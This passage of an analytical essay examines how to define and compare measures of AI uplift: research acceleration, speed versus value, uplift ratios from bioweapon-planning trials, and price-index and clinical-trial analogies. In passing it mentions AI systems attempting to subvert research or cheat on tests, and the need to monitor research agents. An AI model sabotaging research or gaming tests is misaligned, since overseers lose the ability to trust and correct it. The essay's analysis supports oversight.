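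STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. Its first version is mainly about tests of models alone, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies with people. Two companies could meet every requirement and still publish figures that aren't comparable, but readers could see why from the reports.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D, including test results, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-generated work, headcount, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Many concern how well people can still oversee the research, which uplift figures don't measure.

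Capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing, is one of the easiest measures to standardise, because companies already track these costs and tax rules define research spending. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also changes with the price of computing, so it can be a poor guide to automation even when every company defines it the same way. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and everything else, a capital share of 60%. If the price of computing halves and nothing else changes, the share falls to about 43% ($300 million of $700 million), even though AI does as much of the work as before.

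Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect some of these metrics in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest this for capital share, the distribution of computing power, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. They also warn that combining companies' figures without standard protocols could be misleading, especially where the figures depend on judgement. Their own proposal has this weakness, because a total of subversion incidents would mean little if one company counted every attempt to cheat on a test and another counted only sabotage.

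For misuse, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common study design. Researchers would test people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. They would register their plans in advance, preferably in a secure system run by a national AI safety institute, and recruit enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern. The main result would be a ratio:

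*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

Studies would be much easier to compare if they also tested the AI alone. Suppose people score 25 alone and 63 with AI, which gives a *U* of about 2.5. If the AI scores 60 by itself, the participants added little, and a study with different people would probably get a similar result. If the AI scores only 30, the result depends much more on who took part.

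The ratio *U* depends on where the scale starts. Vaccaro and colleagues claim that it allows meaningful comparisons across tasks, fields and studies because it has no units, but this is wrong in general. Suppose graders rate plans from 0 to 4, and the average is 1 without AI and 2 with it, so *U* is 2. If they number the same five grades from 1 to 5, the averages become 2 and 3, and *U* falls to 1.5.

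The published studies they list also count against the claim. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *U* was 2.1 in one Anthropic trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, 1.5 in a later one, and 1.32 in a test about reconstructing a virus. The results of the two written-plan trials differ by 0.6, four times the gap between Opus 4 (1.82) and Opus 4.5 (1.97) on the virus test. Comparing models across trials would therefore mostly measure differences between the trials.

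Vaccaro and colleagues also want regulators to review models whose ratio exceeds a set value, and give a *U* of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. No model could have reached 5 in Anthropic's 2025 trial, because the control group's score limited the ratio to 4. The most useful recommendation from Vaccaro and colleagues is that developers publish all three scores along with the ratio, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

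### Should the law require these figures?

No law appears to require a developer to publish an uplift figure. Chan and colleagues describe two duties that come close. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but they can comply without giving a number. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, but this is an input to research and doesn't show how much AI helped.

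OpenAI wants the law to go further. In its September 2026 report, it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", and that it hoped to help the field develop shared standards of measurement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules at the same time. But OpenAI didn't specify in the report which figures should be mandatory. If a law required companies to report progress without defining it, each could keep its present measure, and the public would get more figures that were no easier to compare.

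Once a figure has legal consequences, companies also have a reason to influence it. Chan and colleagues think some might understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention. A narrow figure can also mislead unintentionally. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the lost computing power was taken up by other models. A legally required figure for Astra alone would have suggested a sharp slowdown, although the total computing power for this work hardly changed.

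A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring totals across all of a company's models and letting an outside evaluator inspect the records behind them. It could also require results for each kind of task but announce the task basket only after the reporting period, so companies wouldn't know in advance which tasks would count most.

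## Settling disputes over what a measure should capture

A law that requires an uplift figure has to define it, and developers, evaluators and economists disagree about the definition. Even full access to every company's data would settle only some of their disagreements.

### Facts, unreachable facts and meanings

Some disagreements concern facts that someone could check. Kwa and Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, disagree about how many extra lines of code Claude uses for the same job, and Anthropic could check this in its own code. When Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well on benchmarks, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered whether the reason was a one-time jump in training compute. The model's price was about five times higher, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. METR, which saw Anthropic's confidential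 figures, later ruled out such a jump as the cause of the acceleration.

Other facts can't be established by any feasible experiment. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's 2026 without AI. The company could take agents away from half its teams, but those teams would still use code and ideas from the other half, so the comparison would probably understate AI's effect. Nobody can ethically test whether novices can make a real biological weapon. People who disagree about such facts can only state ranges or probabilities, and a better definition of the measure won't settle their disagreement.

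In a dispute over meaning, people use one word for different quantities. One can test for this by asking whether they would still report different numbers if they agreed on all the facts. Those facts must include ones that nobody can observe, such as how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Otherwise, the test would misclassify an unanswerable factual question as a question of definition.

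Speed uplift and value uplift mean different things. For METR's engineer, who completes pull requests five times as fast with AI, we know every task, how long each one takes, and the value of each day's work. Even so, the uplift is +67% when measured on old tasks, +124% when measured by value, and +200% when measured on new tasks.

Total and AI-attributable acceleration differ in meaning too, but arguments about them often include a factual dispute. Suppose two people accept METR's estimates that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused 80% of the increase. One reports the total acceleration, 1.9. The other divides that by the pace without AI and reports the AI-attributable acceleration, 1.6. If they also disagreed about whether AI's share was 80% or 50%, that would be a factual dispute, which they probably couldn't settle.

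The choice between well-specified and open-ended tasks also involves both a question of fact and a judgement about what to measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own warning that automatic scoring makes test tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. Whether it does is a question of fact, but people who agree on the facts could still report different figures. Suppose everyone agreed that models improve 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks and 1.1 times as fast on open-ended ones. Someone who counts only well-specified tasks would report 1.9, while someone who gives open-ended tasks four-fifths of the weight would report 1.26.

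### The argument over consumer prices

Price statisticians have had a similar dispute for decades over whether a consumer price index should track the cost of a fixed basket of goods or the cost of keeping the same standard of living.

The Boskin Commission, appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee, estimated in *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) that the US consumer price index would overstate inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Pensions and tax brackets rose with the index, so overstating inflation increased the federal deficit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an overstatement of 1.1 points a year would add $148 billion to the deficit in 2006.

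Part of that overstatement is an error only if the index is meant to track the cost of living. A fixed-basket index, by design, ignores shoppers' switch to cheaper goods. The commission also counted unmeasured improvements in product quality, and the dispute over those is more factual. It recommended that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the index, adopt the cost of living as its objective. *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective a decade later, separates what the commission should have concluded about 1995–96 from how large the bias was after the Bureau's later improvements. Neither question can be answered until people agree on what the index should measure.

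The Bureau told Congress in 1997 that it accepted the cost of living as its objective, and asked for a panel of experts to study the remaining problems. In *At What Price?*, the National Research Council panel could not agree that the cost of living should be the only basis for the index. All its members thought that understanding substitution between goods requires the idea of a constant standard of living, but some doubted that anyone could define one when the goods themselves keep changing.

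The panel nevertheless agreed unanimously on every specific recommendation, sometimes for different reasons. It wanted the Bureau to keep the main monthly index, which combines its categories with fixed weights, and to publish, two years later, a second index that allows for substitution. People who disagree about what uplift means could likewise agree on which figures a company should publish.

The panel also recommended a "conditional" index, which holds outside conditions such as the weather and public services constant, but admitted that economic theory can't determine which conditions to hold constant. Estimates of AI-attributable acceleration have the same problem. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less revenue and probably fewer staff and chips, so the estimate depends on whether it holds staff and chips at their present level or lets them shrink.

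The panel also considered products that nobody could buy before. Some economists would treat a product's arrival as a fall in price from a "virtual" price, at which nobody would have bought it. This is the right idea for Cadillac tasks, whose worth depends on what people would have given up for the result. But the panel doubted that statisticians could estimate virtual prices well and advised against using them in the index. Estimating them for work tasks would probably be harder, since most tasks have no market price.

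The argument over what the Consumer Price Index should capture continues. Twenty-six years after the Boskin Commission, another panel produced the National Academies' *Modernizing the Consumer Price Index for the 21st Century* (2022).

### How clinical trials settle the definition first

Drug regulators took a different approach. In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common guidelines for testing medicines, adopted its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1). ICH asks a trial's sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, to define the estimand before designing the trial by specifying the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary statistic and how to deal with "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts that change what the results mean, such as a patient taking another drug.

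An uplift trial has an intercurrent event when someone in the control group secretly uses a free chatbot. Suppose 30 of 100 people with a company's model complete a procedure. In the control group, 80 people follow the rules and 8 of them succeed, while 20 use a chatbot and 8 of them succeed. ICH describes five strategies, which give different results:

| Strategy | What the figure would describe | Uplift |
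|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The effect of adding the model when people may use a chatbot anyway | 30 − 16 = 14 points |
| Hypothetical | The effect if nobody could use a chatbot | 30 − 10 = 20 points, if the 20 would have done as well as the 80 |
| Composite | The effect if using a chatbot counts as failing | 30 − 8 = 22 points |
| While on treatment | The effect on progress made before anyone opened a chatbot | Requires records of each person's progress |
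| Principal stratum | The effect on people who would follow the rules if placed in the control group | Requires identifying such people in the AI group |

None of these figures is a mistake. A company deciding whether to release a model when free chatbots are already widely available needs a figure close to 14, while one asking how much AI as a whole adds needs one close to 20. The 20 also depends on an assumption that can't be checked in the trial.

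ICH wants the sponsor to derive the estimand from the clinical question, and warns against letting the available data or the method of analysis determine it. AI developers often do the opposite, for example by reporting merged code because they have logs of it. ICH allows some revision of the estimand, because one that nobody can estimate reliably is of little use. In that case, a sponsor can report a figure that is easier to estimate alongside the one that matters more, and explain the limitations of both.

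The addendum also distinguishes a sensitivity analysis, which changes the assumptions but keeps the estimand, from an analysis that changes the estimand. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes all developers' models. Under ICH's rule, the 1.4 doesn't belong in an uncertainty range around the 1.9, because it describes the industry rather than Anthropic alone.

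Requiring an estimand doesn't settle which one is best, and writing one takes practice. *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, December 2025) still listed points that needed explaining six years after ICH adopted the addendum. But a regulator can reject a clearly stated estimand before a trial begins, when nobody yet knows which definition will favour the drug.

### Choosing a measure by its purpose

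The most direct way to settle a dispute over what a measure should capture is to ask which decision the figure should inform. METR reasons this way when it prefers to ask about value rather than speed in surveys, even though respondents find value harder to think about. It wants to know how much AI multiplies an employee's contribution to AI research, and value is closer to that than speed is.

Stating a measure's purpose can turn a dispute over what it should capture into a dispute over facts. If the purpose is to predict the speed of research, well-specified and open-ended tasks should be weighted by how much each kind of work limits that speed, which researchers can study. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete), METR (2026) describes some of the data needed. Researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting AI,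 waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

A purpose doesn't always determine a single measure. METR's survey defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership" would find valuable, but a researcher may value a careful replication that the company's leadership considers a waste of time. This is again a disagreement about what "value" should mean, and someone has to decide whose purpose counts.

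The economists Irving Fisher and Wesley Mitchell had a version of this argument in the 1920s. *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s* (Cruz e Silva and Almeida, 2020) reconstructs it from the two men's publications and letters. Fisher wanted one ideal formula for all price indices, and thought that changing the formula with the subject was as absurd as changing how one calculates a correlation. Mitchell thought that different uses called for different formulas. Fisher had once held a view similar to Mitchell's. In 1902 he criticised another economist, Correa Walsh, for claiming that an index's purpose had nothing to do with how to measure it.

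Mitchell also saw that statisticians rarely get to start from a purpose, because they mostly inherit existing figures. He therefore proposed working out what each method measures and then which uses it suits. This is good advice for readers of published uplift figures. Anthropic's count of merged code, for example, is much better suited to deciding how many code reviewers to hire than to forecasting research progress.

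### Fisher's tests, applied to uplift

Fisher chose his ideal formula by testing 134 candidates on the prices of 36 commodities from 1913 to 1918. He cared most about two tests. The time reversal test requires an index from 1913 to 1918 to be the reciprocal of the index from 1918 to 1913. The factor reversal test requires a price index multiplied by the matching quantity index to equal the change in total spending.

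Time reversal has an obvious meaning for uplift. If gaining AI multiplies productivity by 2, losing it should divide productivity by 2. For METR's engineer with pull requests five times as fast, the results are:

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Geometric mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no AI to AI | 1.67 | 3 | 2.24 |
| From AI to no AI | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Product, which should be 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1 |

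By the old-task measure, the engineer gains 67% from getting AI and loses 67% from giving it up, although getting AI and then giving it up changes nothing.

In a natural version of the factor reversal test, if someone works eight hours both with and without AI, their output should also rise by the same factor as their speed. With the old times as weights, the engineer's output rises from 8 hours' worth of work to 24, a factor of 3, but the old-task speed uplift is only 1.67. With the geometric mean, both factors are 2.24.

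A simpler test, taken from work on price indexes, rules out some popular figures. If no price changes, a price index should stay at 1 regardless of what people buy. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, notes that Étienne Laspeyres introduced this test in 1871 to discredit a rival's index. For uplift, the equivalent is that if AI makes no task faster, the result should be 1 regardless of which tasks people choose to do. Counts of code fail this test, because an engineer without AI who moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests goes from four pull requests to six, an apparent uplift of 1.5. Both of METR's speed measures pass the test.

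Even Fisher's formula, the geometric mean, fails another desirable test, which is that the uplifts from successive changes should multiply to the total uplift. Suppose the value function is (√documents + √pull requests)², one model cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to two, and the next cuts it to one. The geometric means for the two steps are 1.29 and 1.34, which multiply to 1.73, but comparing the first and last days directly gives 1.86. A company could therefore report a higher uplift by skipping the intermediate model.

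Diewert lists about twenty tests that together single out Fisher's formula, but he warns that statisticians disagree about which tests matter and that a different set can lead to a different "best" formula. The statistician George Udny Yule objected in 1923 that Fisher had judged accuracy by how closely 13 formulas agreed, even though it was possible that none of them was right for any particular purpose. Formal tests are therefore best at eliminating bad measures. They can show that counting lines of code is a poor way to measure uplift, but they can't determine whether a regulator should care about total or AI-attributable acceleration.

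### Several measures, or one official measure

Companies could publish a few related measures and let readers choose among them. The Boskin Commission recommended two price indices, a quick monthly one and an annual one that statisticians would revise as better data arrived. The National Research Council's *Index Design and Index Purpose* (2002), a chapter of *At What Price?*, also supports publishing several, but warns that the public may be confused and that the media will emphasise one or a few.

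A family of measures works best when each one captures something clearly different. Old-task, new-task and value uplift would make a reasonable family, because the first two measure speed and can serve as bounds on the third. Ten versions of an automation share would mainly give a company more numbers to choose from.

Alternatively, an accountable body can mandate one measure. Congress did this in 1972, when it tied social security payments to the consumer price index. A mandate settles the dispute in practice, even if nobody has thought about the underlying question. The National Research Council found no reason to believe that members of Congress had considered the difference between the price of a fixed basket and the cost of living. They wanted to protect pensioners from rising living costs and seem to have assumed that the index measured them.

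An official measure also needs rules for changing it. In 1985 the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the price index used for social security, replacing the costs of owning a home with what the home would rent for. The Boskin Commission approved of the new method but criticised the decision not to recalculate earlier years, which left the index 4.7% too high. By a Treasury estimate, the excess had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996 through social security alone. A company or regulator that improves a definition of uplift should recalculate the old figures, especially if the threshold is a multiple of an earlier rate.

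### Improving the concept and the instrument together

The philosopher Hasok Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes how scientists measured temperature before they had a good definition of it. To check that the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. They began with sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with those sensations, and then trusted the instruments enough to correct the sensations. Chang calls this epistemic iteration.

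In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming which fluid expands evenly, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular fluid.

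Nobody can directly check whether equal steps on a capability index are equal amounts of progress, a problem much like that of the mercury thermometer. METR's estimate for Anthropic could therefore range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty. Anthropic could try Regnault's approach by splitting its benchmarks in half and calculating the acceleration from each half. An assumption that gave 1.3 on one half and 2.7 on the other would be less credible than one that gave 1.8 and 2.

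Even if the halves agreed, the scale could still be wrong, because both could share a flaw, such as leaving out work that a program can't grade. We also have no theory of research that could do for uplift what Thomson's did for temperature. Iteration can improve a measure of value or a measure of speed, but it can't determine which to use, because that depends on what people want to know.

### A safety threshold and an economic forecast

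Suppose a company must choose one measure to trigger safeguards against AI-accelerated research, and a finance ministry must choose another to forecast AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP). They should choose differently:

| Choice | Safety threshold | Economic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total or AI-attributable | Total acceleration to start the safeguards, AI's share to design them | AI-attributable |
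| Speed or value | Value of research, with speed figures as bounds | Value of paid work, at market prices |
| Well-specified or open-ended tasks | Well-specified tasks as an early warning | All paid work, weighted by wages |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Act on a modest probability | Use the average |

A company needs to finish its safeguards before its models become dangerous. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to install and, at the old pace of progress, dangerous models are 18 months away. If the pace doubles, dangerous models are nine months away and the company has to start today, even if new staff caused half of the increase. In that case, the ratio of the current pace to the pace without AI would be only 2/1.5 ≈ 1.3, so a company that waited for that ratio to reach a threshold of 2 would start too late.

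A company can start on the safeguards before it works out how much of the increase AI caused, even though one could argue that the threshold exists to detect AI improving itself and that a burst of hiring is harmless by comparison. AI's share still matters for what happens next, because if AI caused most of the increase, the company should monitor its research agents more closely and expect progress to speed up further.

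A measure based on well-specified tasks may exaggerate progress in research as a whole, which is tolerable in an early warning if false alarms do little harm. If acting too late does ten times as much harm as acting unnecessarily, the company should act whenever *p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1, where *p* is the probability that progress has really doubled. It should therefore act once *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. METR's interval implied a probability of roughly 40% for Anthropic, so under this assumption the argument over whether Anthropic had "plausibly" or "probably" crossed its threshold would not have affected the decision.

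For a threshold defined by researcher uplift, such as OpenAI's High level, a company may be able to use the two speed figures instead of estimating value uplift directly. If uplift on old tasks is above the threshold, value uplift is too, and if uplift on new tasks is below the threshold, value uplift is also below it. The company needs a direct estimate only if the threshold falls between the two figures.

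The finance ministry has no reason to prefer errors in one direction, so it should use an average. Cunningham (2025) points out that Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Anthropic's estimate for the US economy, is exact only for small changes in efficiency. An 80% cut in the time a task takes is a large change, so the ministry also has to predict how people will change their work.

GDP also omits some of the value that AI creates. Someone who uses AI to build a useful personal app is better off, but nobody bought or sold the app, so GDP doesn't rise. That gain belongs in a forecast of welfare but not in a forecast of GDP.

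The right weights also depend on the measure's purpose. Suppose AI raises the output of a worker paid $200,000 by 50% and does nothing for a worker paid $50,000. The average gain is 40% if workers are weighted by wages, which suits a forecast of output, and 25% if they are weighted equally, which better describes how much workers in general benefit. The National Research Council draws the same distinction for prices, finding that weighting by spending is arguably right for overall inflation but preferring to weight households equally when the government adjusts benefits.

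### Objections

If companies publish results for each kind of task, readers can apply their own weights and calculate many of the figures they need from the same data. This is the best reply to the objection that choosing a measure by its purpose would require more figures than any company could publish, because investors, regulators, economists and safety researchers would each want their own.

Reweighting has limits, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produced an experimental price index for older Americans by giving more weight to what they buy. From 1984 to 1995, it rose 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the index used for social security. The National Research Council still advised against using it for benefits, because it used the same prices from the same shops as the main index, and older people may shop elsewhere. One developer's coding speedup may likewise be wrong for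 another developer's code, even after reweighting.

Publishing several figures also lets a company quote selectively. It could advertise +200% to investors and quote +67% to a regulator, and both would be true. But a company that publishes only one figure has already selected, and readers can't see what it left out. If all the figures are public, a journalist can at least check the quoted one against the others. Each company could also commit in advance to one headline figure for each use and label the rest as experimental. The National Research Council thinks clearly labelled research indices cause less public confusion.

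The hardest problem is that the party being measured may shape the convention. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten the threshold it applies to itself. Governments have a similar conflict of interest over price indexes, since a lower index reduces what they pay in benefits. The Boskin Commission reported to the Senate committee that dealt with those costs. That doesn't make its estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to get a second opinion from people who aren't responsible for the budget.

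Developers should be involved in the process, because they know best how their research works and what can be measured from their records. The ICH's clinical guidelines offer a model for dividing the work. Experts draft the rules, regulators adopt them, and a sponsor commits to an estimand before it has results. This commitment is a weaker protection with AI companies, because they already hold the logs and can calculate a figure under several definitions before proposing one. A regulator could restore some of that protection by applying a new definition only to data that doesn't exist yet, such as data from next year's work.
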